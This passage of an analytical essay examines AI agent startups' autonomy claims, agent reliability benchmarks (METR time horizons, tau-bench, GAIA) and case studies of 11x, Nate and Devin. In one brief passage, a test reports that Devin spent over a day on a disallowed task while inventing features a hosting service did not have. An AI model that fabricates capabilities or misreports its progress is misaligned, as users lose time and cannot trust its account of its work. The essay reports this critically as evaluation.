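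Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, announced in February that he was joining OpenAI. MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI* reported that the company was already sponsoring the project. Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberger* that he would help with OpenAI's products while a foundation took over OpenClaw. A startup selling a similar agent now had to worry about both a free rival and a model developer that had hired the rival's creator.

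Early adopters don't represent other users well. They tend to enjoy new software and know how to fix it. Someone who tries an agent on her own calendar also chooses the risk and bears most of any loss herself. A support worker in a shoe shop who used an agent would be letting it spend her employer's money and testing it on customers who never agreed to that.

### When the employer decides

Employees may also use agents because their employer requires it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows developers at a company that told them to double their output. The paper measures output in pull requests, the code changes that developers submit for colleagues to review. Developers can cheat on a target like this by splitting one change into several.

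The study found little sign that developers were splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61 by April 2026, whereas splitting would have made it smaller. At that month's level of AI use, the number of pull requests per developer was up by about 77 percent (0.57 log points) and the number of changed lines by about 125 percent (0.81 log points). The off-hours share of developers' activity also rose from 7 to 11 percent, and they worked about one more day a month. That extra day is an increase of about 8 percent, far too small to explain the growth in pull requests and changed lines.

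The date of the mandate made a difference of only about 9 percent. Each developer's output began to rise when they started using AI, and was double its earlier level after about nine months. The tools therefore seem to have raised output more than the mandate did, although the mandate may have led some developers to adopt them. Pull requests are also a poor measure of autonomy, because a developer who studies every line the agent writes can submit as many as one who glances at the summary.

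As the study's title suggests, agents can produce more than people have time to check. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found the same problem at a company that uses agents more heavily than almost any other. By August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic's staff logged six times as many hours as the staff did. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The agents, meanwhile, spent around 80 percent of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*

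When approvals decline, logs alone don't show whether users want agents to have more autonomy or have run out of time to supervise them. An employee whose agents wait for her most of the day has a strong reason to stop approving each step, whether or not she trusts them.

### Who withheld autonomy

Many programmers wanted agents to have autonomy, contrary to the claim that users did not. They let an agent choose the files and commands, and the more experienced ones often turned off step-by-step approval. Code suits this because a developer can run it and see whether it works. In law, medicine or finance, checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic expects trust to grow more slowly there.

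The claim is more accurate about planning, since people kept most decisions about what to do even in Claude Code. It is also more accurate about workers who think an agent threatens their jobs. For *Working with AI* (2026), economists at Anthropic interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Many of these companies had picked a workflow and automated it from the top down. TechRadar's *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* reports that this provoked resistance from the experts whose help the companies needed, and that some automations were fragile or abandoned. The interview sample excludes companies that gave up on Claude, so failures may be more common than it suggests.

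Inc. Russia lists the volume of AI output that people had to check as the most common obstacle (49 mentions), followed by staff resistance (43) and the need for expert review and testing (42). Customer skepticism had 13 mentions and regulation had four. Two of the top three obstacles concern the work of checking, which a company can reduce by using a more reliable agent or by reviewing less of the output.

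One company hoped AI would let it avoid 90 percent of its planned hiring of application processors. Its staff still spent more than ten minutes checking some applications, although two minutes was reportedly enough. They may have feared for their jobs or known of mistakes that a two-minute check would miss. At another company, resistance from employees forced managers to withdraw an agent already in use. Claude Code's users had chosen to give up their own approvals and could restore them at any time, but at these two companies managers wanted the autonomy and workers refused it. A startup could therefore win a contract with a company whose staff kept checking every case.

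## What controlled tests say about reliability

Controlled tests can help show whether employees have good reason to check every case, because the tester chooses the tasks and can tell whether the agent got them right. But most tests report a single success rate, which can't show whether an agent is ready to work unsupervised.

### Errors over many steps

Settling a refund takes an agent several steps, from finding the order to replying to the customer. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, its errors at different steps are independent of each other, and one error ruins the result. It then completes a task of n steps correctly with probability p^n:

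- at 99 percent per step, 0.99^50, or about 61 percent of 50-step tasks
- at 95 percent per step, 0.95^20, or about 36 percent of 20-step tasks

If a task succeeds only when every step does, and errors are independent, an agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right fails nearly two thirds of 20-step tasks. To complete 95 percent of 50-step tasks, it would have to get 99.9 percent of its steps right.

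Real agents can do better than the formula predicts, partly because their errors aren't independent. Suppose 5 customers in 100 write in a language the agent can't read, and it gets every step wrong for them and every step right for everyone else. It is still right on 95 percent of steps, but now it completes 95 percent of cases.

Agents can also repair their own mistakes. If an agent notices and fixes four of every five errors, a 5 percent error rate per step falls to 1 percent, and it completes 82 percent of 20-step tasks instead of 36 percent. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributed recent progress mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. Some mistakes can't be repaired, though. An agent can recalculate a wrong amount before it pays a refund, but once it has paid the wrong customer, the shop may never get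 the money back.

### Succeeding on every attempt

The measure pass^k counts a task as passed only if an agent succeeds in all k attempts at it. Pass@k is more flattering because it requires only one success, which is also all a startup needs to record a demonstration.

Suppose two agents each have an overall success rate of 80 percent. An erratic agent has an 80 percent chance of success on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on 80 percent of the tasks and always fails on the rest. With five attempts at each task, their results are very different:

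| | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 99.97% | 33% |
| Steady agent | 80% | 80% |

The shop could find out which cases the steady agent gets wrong, perhaps exchanges or foreign orders, send those to a worker, and let the agent handle the rest unchecked. The erratic agent might get any case wrong, so someone would have to check them all.

Real agents fall between these extremes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its overall success rate would be 50 percent, and it would pass about 34 percent of the tasks on all of six attempts. An agent with an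 even chance on every task would pass fewer than 2 percent of them on all six.

### How long a task, and how reliably?

METR measures an AI agent's capability in human working time. It pays skilled people to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time.

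Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. In February 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 14 hours 30 minutes for 50 percent success and 1 hour 3 minutes for 80 percent. METR corrected a statistical mistake the following month, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the 50 percent figure as 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. Its 80 percent horizon was about four hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

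Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50 percent standard doesn't address reliable performance at all. He is right for a company deciding whether to remove its reviewers, because even at 80 percent, one task in five fails. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

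METR's curve, which relates the logarithm of the odds of success to the logarithm of task length, suggests how demanding that standard would be. Going from 50 to 80 percent success multiplies the odds by 4 and, on the February figures for Opus 4.6, makes the tasks about 14 times shorter. Going from 50 to 99 percent multiplies the odds by 99. On a logarithmic scale that is 3.3 times as far, so the tasks become 14^3.3, or about 6,000, times shorter, and the 99 percent horizon would be roughly nine seconds. This is an extrapolation, and the true figure could be much longer, but a 14-hour horizon at 50 percent success gives a customer no reason to leave the agent alone for an afternoon.

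By 2026, the test was also becoming too easy to measure the best models well. METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. Lee reports that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's newer suite has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). METR warns on its website that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

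METR published longer and more open-ended tests in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

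Equal proportional increases in the length of tasks an AI can complete don't represent equal gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. It finds that difficulty barely changes between tasks that take a human two minutes and those that take 30. A model can therefore progress from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

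### Has reliability kept up?

The most direct evidence on reliability comes from a Princeton University team that includes Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, on two existing benchmarks. In τ-bench, agents handle simulated customer-service conversations and can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. GAIA has 165 broader assistant tasks that require web browsing, work with files and multi-step reasoning.

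The researchers ran every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail 20 percent of the time, and changed the format of the data agents received. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was. Their overall reliability score averages the agent's consistency, its resistance to these disturbances, and the accuracy of its confidence.

Reliability rose much less than accuracy, improving moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents handled broken tools well but were more sensitive to wording, so a customer who writes "end my plan" might get a different result from one who writes "cancel my subscription". Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task.

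New agents may make fewer mistakes than old ones even though their reliability scores have risen slowly. To measure how consistently an agent gets the same outcome, the researchers calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the results. The erratic agent with an 80 percent chance on every task scores 0.36, and the steady one scores 1. But an agent that always fails also scores 1. If an agent improves from always failing a task to solving it half the time, its score on that task falls from 1 to 0, even though it has become more useful. This measure separates reliability from capability, but it makes the slow rise in reliability look worse than it would to a customer who mainly counts errors.

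Agents have become better calibrated, so when a newer model reports 80 percent confidence, its success rate is more likely to be close to 80 percent. But an agent that is right in 80 percent of cases could report 80 percent confidence in every one, which wouldn't help choose which to send to a worker. For handoffs, its confidence has to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. Agents have generally improved at this on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse. An agent's confidence may therefore be useful for choosing which refund requests to hand over but a poor guide to its errors on a less structured assignment.

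The recent models also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, and serious violations were rare. For every model, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The customer-service results come from only 26 airline tasks in τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues excluded the other 24 because they contained errors such as wrong answer keys. With so few tasks, an 80 percent success rate could have a standard error of up to about 8 points, so a modest improvement from one model to another might be due to chance. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both older than GPT-6 Astra.

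### Tests closer to office work

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated software company with internal websites and data. Like a "digital worker", each agent had to browse the web, write code, run programs and message simulated coworkers. The best agent completed 30 percent of the tasks on its own. It completed a good share of the simpler tasks but could not do the long and difficult ones. Models have improved greatly since then, so the score is weak evidence about agents in 2026. It does show how far agent products were from doing a whole office job when startups began selling them as digital workers.

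More recent figures come from OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work with agents, which aren't a controlled test because the researchers choose what to delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in March 2026, and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The agents still failed more than half of these tasks without help, even though their users were AI researchers with access to the company's newest models.

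Success depended heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports success rates of 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. It adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

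Naam uses company records like these to argue that METR's tests greatly overstate what agents can do at work. He calculates that agents succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. Both are far below the four hours he gives for Mythos Preview on METR's chart.

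Part of the difference comes from how METR measures human time. Its experts start with little background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. An employee who already knows the company's systems might finish much sooner. Researchers may also give their agents harder problems as the models improve, which would lower the success rate even if the agents hadn't become worse. But a startup that claims to replace experienced staff is competing with people who know the company's systems, so the workplace figures are closer to what its customers should expect.

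### With and without a supervisor

A high failure rate doesn't prove that adding a person would help. In METR's tests, the agents work alone, and Rabanser and colleagues tested no version with a human reviewer, so neither set of results shows how many errors supervision would remove.

According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, a news report on OpenAI's September figures, more than half of the agents' successes on four- to eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If those tasks would otherwise have failed, intervention more than doubled the number of completed tasks. But nobody reran the tasks without human intervention, so some of them might have succeeded anyway.

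Human involvement can also make results worse. Suppose a reviewer catches half of an agent's errors but wrongly changes 2 percent of its correct decisions. If the agent is right in 80 cases out of 100, the reviewer fixes 10 errors and introduces 1.6, which raises accuracy to 88.4 percent. If the agent is right in 98 cases, the same reviewer fixes one error and introduces almost two, which lowers accuracy to about 97 percent. Review stops improving accuracy once the agent is right about 96 percent of the time. These numbers are illustrative, but there is a break-even point whenever a reviewer sometimes overrules correct decisions. Review could still be worthwhile above that point if the errors it catches are much more serious than the ones it introduces.

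A startup could find out whether its own product needs a human reviewer by randomly assigning refund cases to the agent alone or to the agent with a reviewer, then comparing the cost of errors and the minutes of work. Without such a trial, sellers and critics have weak grounds for claiming, respectively, that customers no longer need a reviewer or that a reviewer always makes the product safer.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that autonomous agents need to be more reliable than assistants. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest could be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. The difference holds only if the assistant's user catches the failures instead of approving everything.

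### Too early in 2024, good enough in 2026?

A founder who launched an unreliable agent in 2024 could argue that models improved so quickly that the same product was good enough by 2026 when run on a newer model. If so, the investors who funded the early years were right to invest despite the first results.

METR's curve gives a rough idea of how much improvement to expect. Suppose that in early 2024 an agent succeeded on 80 percent of the tasks that take a person five minutes. If its time horizon doubled every four months for two years, the horizon would grow 64-fold. With a curve as steep as the one for Opus 4.6, the agent would then succeed on about 97 percent of those five-minute tasks, failing one in 37 instead of one in five. That could be enough for sorting messages, where a mistake does little harm, but a shop that required 99 percent accuracy for paying refunds would still need a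 reviewer.

The reply is most convincing for software tasks with a definite right answer. Lee puts the horizon of OpenAI's o1 at 40 minutes in December 2024 and that of Opus 4.6 at 12 hours 14 months later. An agent can often run its code, see that it fails and try again, so it can benefit from much of this improvement without a person's help. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) describes a survey in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the company's newest internal model to working with both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. This is impressive evidence of progress, but the survey measures the model's value to an expert who directs it.

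The founder's reply is plausible for customer service, within limits. Recent agents violate fewer rules and are better at recognizing cases they may get wrong, so a shop might let one settle small, ordinary refunds and require approval for the rest. Agents got some amounts wrong on τ-bench, which is a reason to keep a limit on what they can pay. For open-ended assistant work, Rabanser and colleagues found too little improvement in reliability to support the founder's case.

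Reliability is weakest where the work depends on judgment. In November, METR's tests included asking models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on coding and mathematics by automatically rewarding correct answers, but this is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. A founder who launched an autonomous consulting agent in 2024 and waited for models to improve would therefore have gained less than one who launched a coding agent.

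Trends in one field also can't establish when agents will reach a given level in another. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with less robust data. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but different starting levels, and it expects time horizons across all valuable work to span several orders of magnitude.

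Even where the 2026 product works, its founder didn't have to remove the human reviewer in 2024. The startup could have sold the agent with human approvals and dropped them for each type of refund once a newer model handled it well, the path Sequoia described in *Generative AI's Act o1*. Customers would have had the same product by 2026, with fewer errors along the way, but the founder could not have claimed full autonomy two years early. That claim probably helped the founder raise money more than it helped a shop that had to correct the refunds, though it could also have attracted buyers who wanted to cut payroll.

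### Models, products and the price of mistakes

Most of these tests measure a model with fairly standard software around it, and a startup's product can perform differently. Rabanser and colleagues used one such setup per benchmark and acknowledge that others could give different reliability results. A refund startup could use ordinary code to calculate the amount and block any payment above the original price, which would prevent many of the most common errors on τ-bench. But it could also choose a cheaper, weaker model to protect its profit margin. Tests of the products themselves, such as the independent trial of Devin and customers' trials of sales agents from the startup 11x, are better evidence about a particular seller's claims.

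Benchmarks also treat mistakes differently than customers do. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that METR scores its tasks automatically, that few of them punish mistakes, and that none involves dealing with other autonomous agents. METR itself found that agents did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. Code that passes every automatic test can still be too badly organized for a colleague to use.

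A plain success rate counts a refund that is $5 too high and a refund sent to a stranger as one failure each. Rabanser and colleagues do weight rule violations by severity, giving 0.25 points for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. A serious leak of customers' personal data therefore counts as much as four minor violations, though it could cost a shop more than thousands of slightly wrong refunds.

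## Startups whose claims were checked

Customers, reporters and prosecutors have checked startups' claims about autonomy. Unlike most controlled tests, their checks cover the whole product, including any work people do behind the scenes.

### 11x and its digital salespeople

In November 2024, Andreessen Horowitz led a $50 million investment in 11x, a startup that sells AI agents to sales teams. Its main agent, Alice, does the job of a sales development representative, who finds possible customers, writes to them and works out which are worth a salesperson's time. Schmidt, Morrissey and Amble (2024) announced the deal for the venture firm in *Investing in 11x*, writing that 11x's digital workers "actually work" and that Alice had three times the response rate of human representatives. 11x (2024) gave the same figure in its press release and called the new version of Alice "fully autonomous".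 Its founder, Hasan Sukkar, promised that each new digital worker would replace the work of 11 full-time employees.

The investors urged readers to try the product, so their audience included customers. Neither announcement gives the number of messages Alice had sent or identifies the human representatives she was compared with. A higher response rate doesn't necessarily mean more sales, since people can reply to say no. In its standard notice, the firm says it hasn't independently verified information from outside sources, including companies it has invested in. The statement that the workers "actually work" is therefore weak evidence that anyone at the firm had tested them.

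Sukkar described 11x in terms close to the replacement thesis. McKay's *11x Raises $50M Series B led by a16z for AI "Digital Workers"* quotes him as writing, "We're turning code into labor." Rampell, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, had written three months earlier that software was becoming labor. Sukkar may have borrowed the phrase, but he probably didn't get the idea from Rampell. ZoomInfo's *11x Review* (2026) says he founded 11x in September 2022 on the premise that businesses should buy work instead of software. If so, Andreessen Horowitz chose a founder who already agreed with it. The review appeared years later, though, and may repeat the company's own account of its origins.

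In March 2025, TechCrunch reported that ZoomInfo, which sells sales data and software, had tried 11x's product and found that it did "significantly worse" than ZoomInfo's own sales staff. ZoomInfo sells competing tools, so it had an interest in the result, but comparing the agent with the employees it would replace is the test that matters to a buyer. ZoomInfo said it wasn't a customer and had never given 11x permission to display its logo. TechCrunch reported that Airtable wasn't a customer either, though McKay's article had named it as a client. According to Salesmotion, which also sells sales software, 11x told TechCrunch that the logos had stayed on its website through human error.

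The most serious accusation against 11x was about how it counted revenue. It sold one-year contracts that customers could leave after three months. According to the allegations summarized in *AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, from the startup finance newsletter OnlyCFO, 11x counted the full year's revenue from the start and kept counting it after customers had left. For example, if 100 customers each signed for $60,000 and 75 left at the first opportunity, a startup counting this way would claim $6 million in annual revenue, while the remaining customers would be worth only $1.5 million a year.

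TechCrunch reported that 11x claimed about $14 million in annual recurring revenue, but that only about $3 million came from customers past the trial period. An employee said the company was losing 70 to 80 percent of its customers. These figures are roughly consistent, because 20 to 30 percent of $14 million is $2.8–4.2 million. But the $3 million probably understates what the contracts were worth, since some customers still in their first three months would have stayed.

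11x replied that its early customers had left at a high rate but that retention had since reached 79 percent. If that rate is annual, it is an ordinary problem for a new product, but if it is quarterly, only 39 percent of revenue is left after a year. 11x also said that it reported contracted revenue, meaning the value of signed deals, and that its investors knew this. The newsletter OnlyCFO points out that no accounting rule defines annual recurring revenue and that three-month exits are fairly common. It said that 11x had more likely been careless than fraudulent, but that deliberately hiding lost customers could be fraud.

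If investors did know how 11x counted, they valued the company highly despite knowing that many customers could soon leave. TechCrunch also described an investor whose checks before investing had found the product weak. So a fund could discover the problem, and one that invested anyway may have been betting that the product would improve. Both lead investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Benchmark, publicly defended 11x after the report, and Andreessen Horowitz denied considering a lawsuit.

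Sukkar stepped down as chief executive in May 2025, saying that "different growth phases demand different leadership strengths", according to Tech.eu's *Founder of a16z-backed 11x steps down as CEO* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *CEO of Andreessen-Backed AI Startup 11x Steps Down* reported that he stayed on as non-executive chairman and had strongly denied the allegations a month before he stepped down.

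None of these complaints was about people secretly doing Alice's work. An agent can send every message by itself and still do the job worse than the staff it replaces, so the claim that Alice was autonomous may have been accurate even if the product did not work as claimed.

By 2026, ZoomInfo was more complimentary, writing that 11x "delivers on its promise" of autonomous sales work in a marketing page that also recommends ZoomInfo's own software. Rivals rarely concede this, but the page reports no new comparison with ZoomInfo's staff and relies partly on 11x's published case studies. ZoomInfo also advises customers to expect one team member to spend about a quarter of their time on setup for at least 30 days, and to wait about three months for full performance. If Alice, 11x's sales agent, took as long in 2024, customers had to decide whether to leave just as it was due to reach full performance.

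Prabhav Jain, who replaced Sukkar, changed whom the company sells to. *I showed a16z our entire agent stack* (Jain, 2026) describes an AI tool that estimates whether a prospective customer will benefit. 11x's salespeople close a deal only if the tool's score is above 85 percent. Jain calls selling to the wrong customer the most expensive mistake a young company can make. The rule would reduce the number of disappointed customers even if Alice hadn't improved.

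### Nate's automation rate

Nate, a company Albert Saniger founded in 2018, promised that its shopping app could buy a product from any online store with a single tap, filling in the size, address and payment details itself. In April 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued Saniger for misleading investors, and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud. He has pleaded not guilty. The account of his conduct below is the government's allegation, and no court had ruled on it by June 2026.

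According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Saniger gave a venture fund a pitch document that described Nate as an assistant able to "transact online without human intervention". An employee of the fund asked him about the "failure rate today in terms of when a human needs to get involved". In February 2020, Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93 to 97 percent of the time, and more than 99 percent on the sites that Nate's target customers used most. The SEC alleges that people, many of them contract workers in the Philippines, were placing virtually all the orders by hand. The fund invested $4 million five weeks after his answer.

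An employee of the fund had also tried the app, and the purchase appeared to go through as promised. The SEC alleges that Saniger had engineers stand by during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors whose later orders they should complete quickly by hand. An investor therefore couldn't tell from a test purchase how autonomous the app was, because the result looked the same whether software or a contractor had placed the order.

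Nate raised about $34 million more in a round that closed in June 2021. That month, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero". According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, Saniger also restricted access to a dashboard that showed the rate and told employees that the data was a trade secret.

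The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2022 that Nate had handled between 60 and 100 percent of its 2021 transactions manually, according to Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI' that was secretly overseas contract workers*. That range is compatible with an automation rate of zero in June, because the SEC says Nate began using simpler automated bots for a significant share of orders that autumn. After The Information's report, Nate failed to raise its next round. The company closed in January 2023, and its investors lost nearly all their money.

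Nate is the clearest known example of an investor asking directly about the automation rate. The fund had good reason to ask, because an investor who didn't know the rate couldn't tell whether Nate would become more profitable as it grew or just hire more people. In a hypothetical case where the app handled a million orders a month and each order processed by hand took a contractor ten minutes, Nate would need about 1,000 full-time contractors with no automation and about 50 with 95 percent automation.

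If the allegations are true, Saniger thought investors cared so much about automation that he staged demonstrations and hid the real automation rate from most of his staff. He could have described Nate as a call center with a convenient app and plans to automate, but he evidently expected to raise less money that way. Prosecutors say he also told the public that the app was autonomous.

However, the case has little to do with the replacement thesis. Shoppers don't employ anyone to type in their addresses, so Nate wasn't competing for a wage budget. Its investors seem to have wanted a business that could grow without hiring, the "scalable" model that Brynjolfsson says many investors prefer. That preference gives investors a reason to favor autonomy even when an agent replaces no employee.

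Nate is also weak evidence about language-model agents. Saniger raised the money between 2019 and 2021, and the company closed before startups began selling "digital workers". No model at the time could reliably do what he described, but a founder making the same promise in 2026 might be telling the truth. The case shows that some investors were asking about human involvement years before Foundation Capital and Sequoia published their essays, so the essays can't have created that interest.

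Saniger's case may be the first of its kind to reach trial. *The First Real Test* (2026), a client alert from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that defends companies against the SEC, reported in June that pretrial motions were due in September and a conference was set for November 5. The civil case was moving more slowly because the SEC had to serve Saniger in Spain.

### Devin, before and after the tests

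Cognition introduced Devin on its blog in March 2024 as "the world's first fully autonomous AI software engineer". The full announcement, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), more modestly described a teammate that could build software alongside an engineer or complete tasks independently "for you to review". An engineer who reviews every result has a much larger role than an observer with an emergency switch.

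Wu, Cognition's chief executive, also published a test result that contradicted the slogan. Devin solved 13.86 percent of a sample of real software problems, about seven times the previous best, but failed about six in every seven. The announcement invited engineers to join a waiting list and named the company's backers. One of them, Sarah Guo, argued at the Fortune conference that December that agents did work.

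Wu wrote that Devin could do real jobs from Upwork, a website where people hire freelancers. Carl Brown, a software developer with a YouTube channel, disputed the demonstration in April 2024, according to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*. He said that Devin hadn't completed the advertised task and had instead fixed errors in code it had written itself. The person who had posted the job later supported him.

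Cognition opened Devin to everyone in December 2024, for $500 a month. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, tested it on 20 tasks from their own work at Answer.AI, a research and development company:

| Type of task | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analyzing existing code | 0 | 2 | 2 |
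| Changing existing code | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All tasks | 3 | 3 | 14 |

TweakTown's headline failure rate of 85 percent counts the three inconclusive tasks as failures. The rate in the table is 70 percent. With only 20 tasks, the success rate is also very uncertain. If the tasks were a random sample of the team's work, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 3 to 38 percent. Even 38 percent is far too low for an engineer who works unsupervised.

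Devin's results by type of task are as damaging as the total. It succeeded at none of the nine tasks that involved existing code, which is what engineers at established companies mostly work on. At least six of the 14 failures involved nbdev or FastHTML, programming tools that the Answer.AI team relies on, so another company might have had better results. But Husain found that Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, worked with the team's tools because he could correct it as it went.

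Husain and colleagues were bothered less by the failures than by the time they spent trying to fix them. They couldn't predict which tasks Devin would succeed at. When they asked it to do something a hosting service didn't allow, Devin spent more than a day trying and made up features the service didn't have. One tester worked with Devin on a feature for several hours, gave up, and wrote it himself in about 90 minutes.

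As a rough illustration, suppose a task takes an engineer 90 minutes by hand, and giving it to an agent takes ten minutes of briefing and checking. If she does the task herself as soon as the agent fails, she spends 10 minutes on a success and 100 on a failure, so she saves time on average if the agent succeeds more than 11 percent of the time. If she first spends an hour trying to rescue each failure, the agent has to succeed more than 47 percent of the time. With Devin's 15 percent success rate, she would save a little time in the first case and lose time in the second. A product that stopped early and asked for help could therefore be more useful than one that kept going, even with the same model.

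In *Testing Devin* (2024), another early customer, an engineer at the AI company Liquid AI, recounts a similar experience. The engineer spent $212 giving Devin ten tasks on the company's chat application. Devin fully completed only the simplest task and partly completed one other. The code for the simplest task received some comments in review, but the engineer could accept it without changes.

The engineer's company kept its subscription anyway, and used Devin as a collaborator rather than the autonomous engineer Cognition had sold. In *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025), the same engineer explains that Devin became useful once they expected it to do 30 to 50 percent of the work instead of all of it, and split large functions into smaller ones that it could test.

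Cognition began changing its description of Devin before either customer published a test. In a June 2024 update, it said it was working with companies and developers to make Devin "more collaborative". That December, it advised customers to work with Devin as they would with human teammates, through chat messages and comments on its code. Cognition had used the slogan of full autonomy at launch, and the more collaborative wording appeared as customers began using the product. This timing fits the idea that startups make their strongest claims when they are seeking attention and money, but Cognition had already raised its $21 million by the launch and was also trying to attract customers.

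About 18 months after the launch, Cognition published *Devin's 2025 Performance Review*, which rated the agent as senior at understanding a company's code but "junior at execution". Cognition also said that engineering teams at thousands of companies, including Goldman Sachs and Santander, were using Devin. The startup, which had promised to replace the engineer's work, later described code review as the new bottleneck and began selling a tool to help reviewers understand complicated changes.

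Cognition's business grew rapidly after the bad reviews. Sacra's *Cognition* estimates that Devin's annual recurring revenue rose from $1 million in September 2024 to $73 million in June 2025, and that the whole company, including the code editor Windsurf, which it had bought, reached $1 billion in September 2026. Sacra puts the company's valuation at $48 billion. The early investors probably did very well out of a product that failed most of its first independent tests, and a fund looking for a few huge winners should want to make bets like that. Models also improved greatly over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from the bold launch.

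### A narrower claim that held up

Cognition's best-supported claim, made in the body of its announcement, is that Devin can complete tasks independently for someone to review. Amplifying, a service that tracks coding agents, counts the pull requests Devin opens in public GitHub projects and found that people had accepted 38,374 of 63,599, or 60.3 percent, over eight weeks from June to August 2026 (Amplifying, 2026).

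This is good evidence that Devin can finish work that others will use, and it doesn't depend on Cognition's figures. It isn't comparable with Answer.AI's 15 percent, however, because by 2026 users had learned which tasks to give Devin, and the count omits any task that Devin abandoned before proposing a change. The tracker also leaves out the private code of large companies, which are among Cognition's most important customers.

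The figures are less clear about how closely people supervised Devin. Only 4.9 percent of the accepted changes had a review recorded on GitHub. Some developers may have accepted Devin's code without looking at it, in which case Devin had more autonomy than Wu's announcement described. Others may have read the code carefully without leaving a formal review, as people working alone often do. In either case, people started the tasks. The 12,596 most recently sampled pull requests were opened by 1,756 users, or about seven each.

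Cognition's stronger claim of full autonomy in March 2024 did not hold up, and later improvements did not help a customer who paid $500 that December.

### What regulators go after

Regulators pursued false claims about technology long before AI agents. Quinn Emanuel compares Nate with Theranos, which raised more than $700 million for a blood-testing device and, the SEC alleged, ran most samples on other companies' machines. In both cases, the government accused the company of getting its results by undisclosed means. The SEC didn't need a new law for AI, because it already treated raising money with false statements about a company's main technology as fraud.

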